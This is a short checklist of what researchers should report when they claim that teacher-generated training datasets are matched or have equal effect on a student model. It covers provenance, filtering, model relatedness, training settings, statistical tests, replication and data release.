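- **The claim.** Which property the sets share (prompts, conduct, surface statistics, provenance or effect on a student), and which ingredient is meant to differ.
- **Provenance.** The model and version that wrote each arm, its full instructions, the sampling settings and seeds, and the author of any inserted or rewritten text.
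- **Selection.** Every filter and judge with its instructions, how many examples each removed from each arm, and the number of different examples and tokens left.
- **Relatedness.** Whether the teacher, judge and student share a base model or a family.
- **Training and testing.** The LoRA rank or use of full fine-tuning, the learning rate and how the researchers chose it, the number of passes over the data, and the system prompts in training and in tests.
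- **Tests of the data.** Each test that compared the arms, with its sample size and the smallest difference it could have detected.
- **Replication.** The number of independently generated datasets per arm, the result for each, and an interval based on the variation between them.
- **Margin.** For a claim of equal effect, the margin, the reason for it and the date on which the researchers fixed it.

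The researchers should also release the training sets, including the discarded examples, so that others can score them for traits the original study did not cover. Researchers who can report only the prompts and topics should say that the arms share those, not that the arms are "matched".
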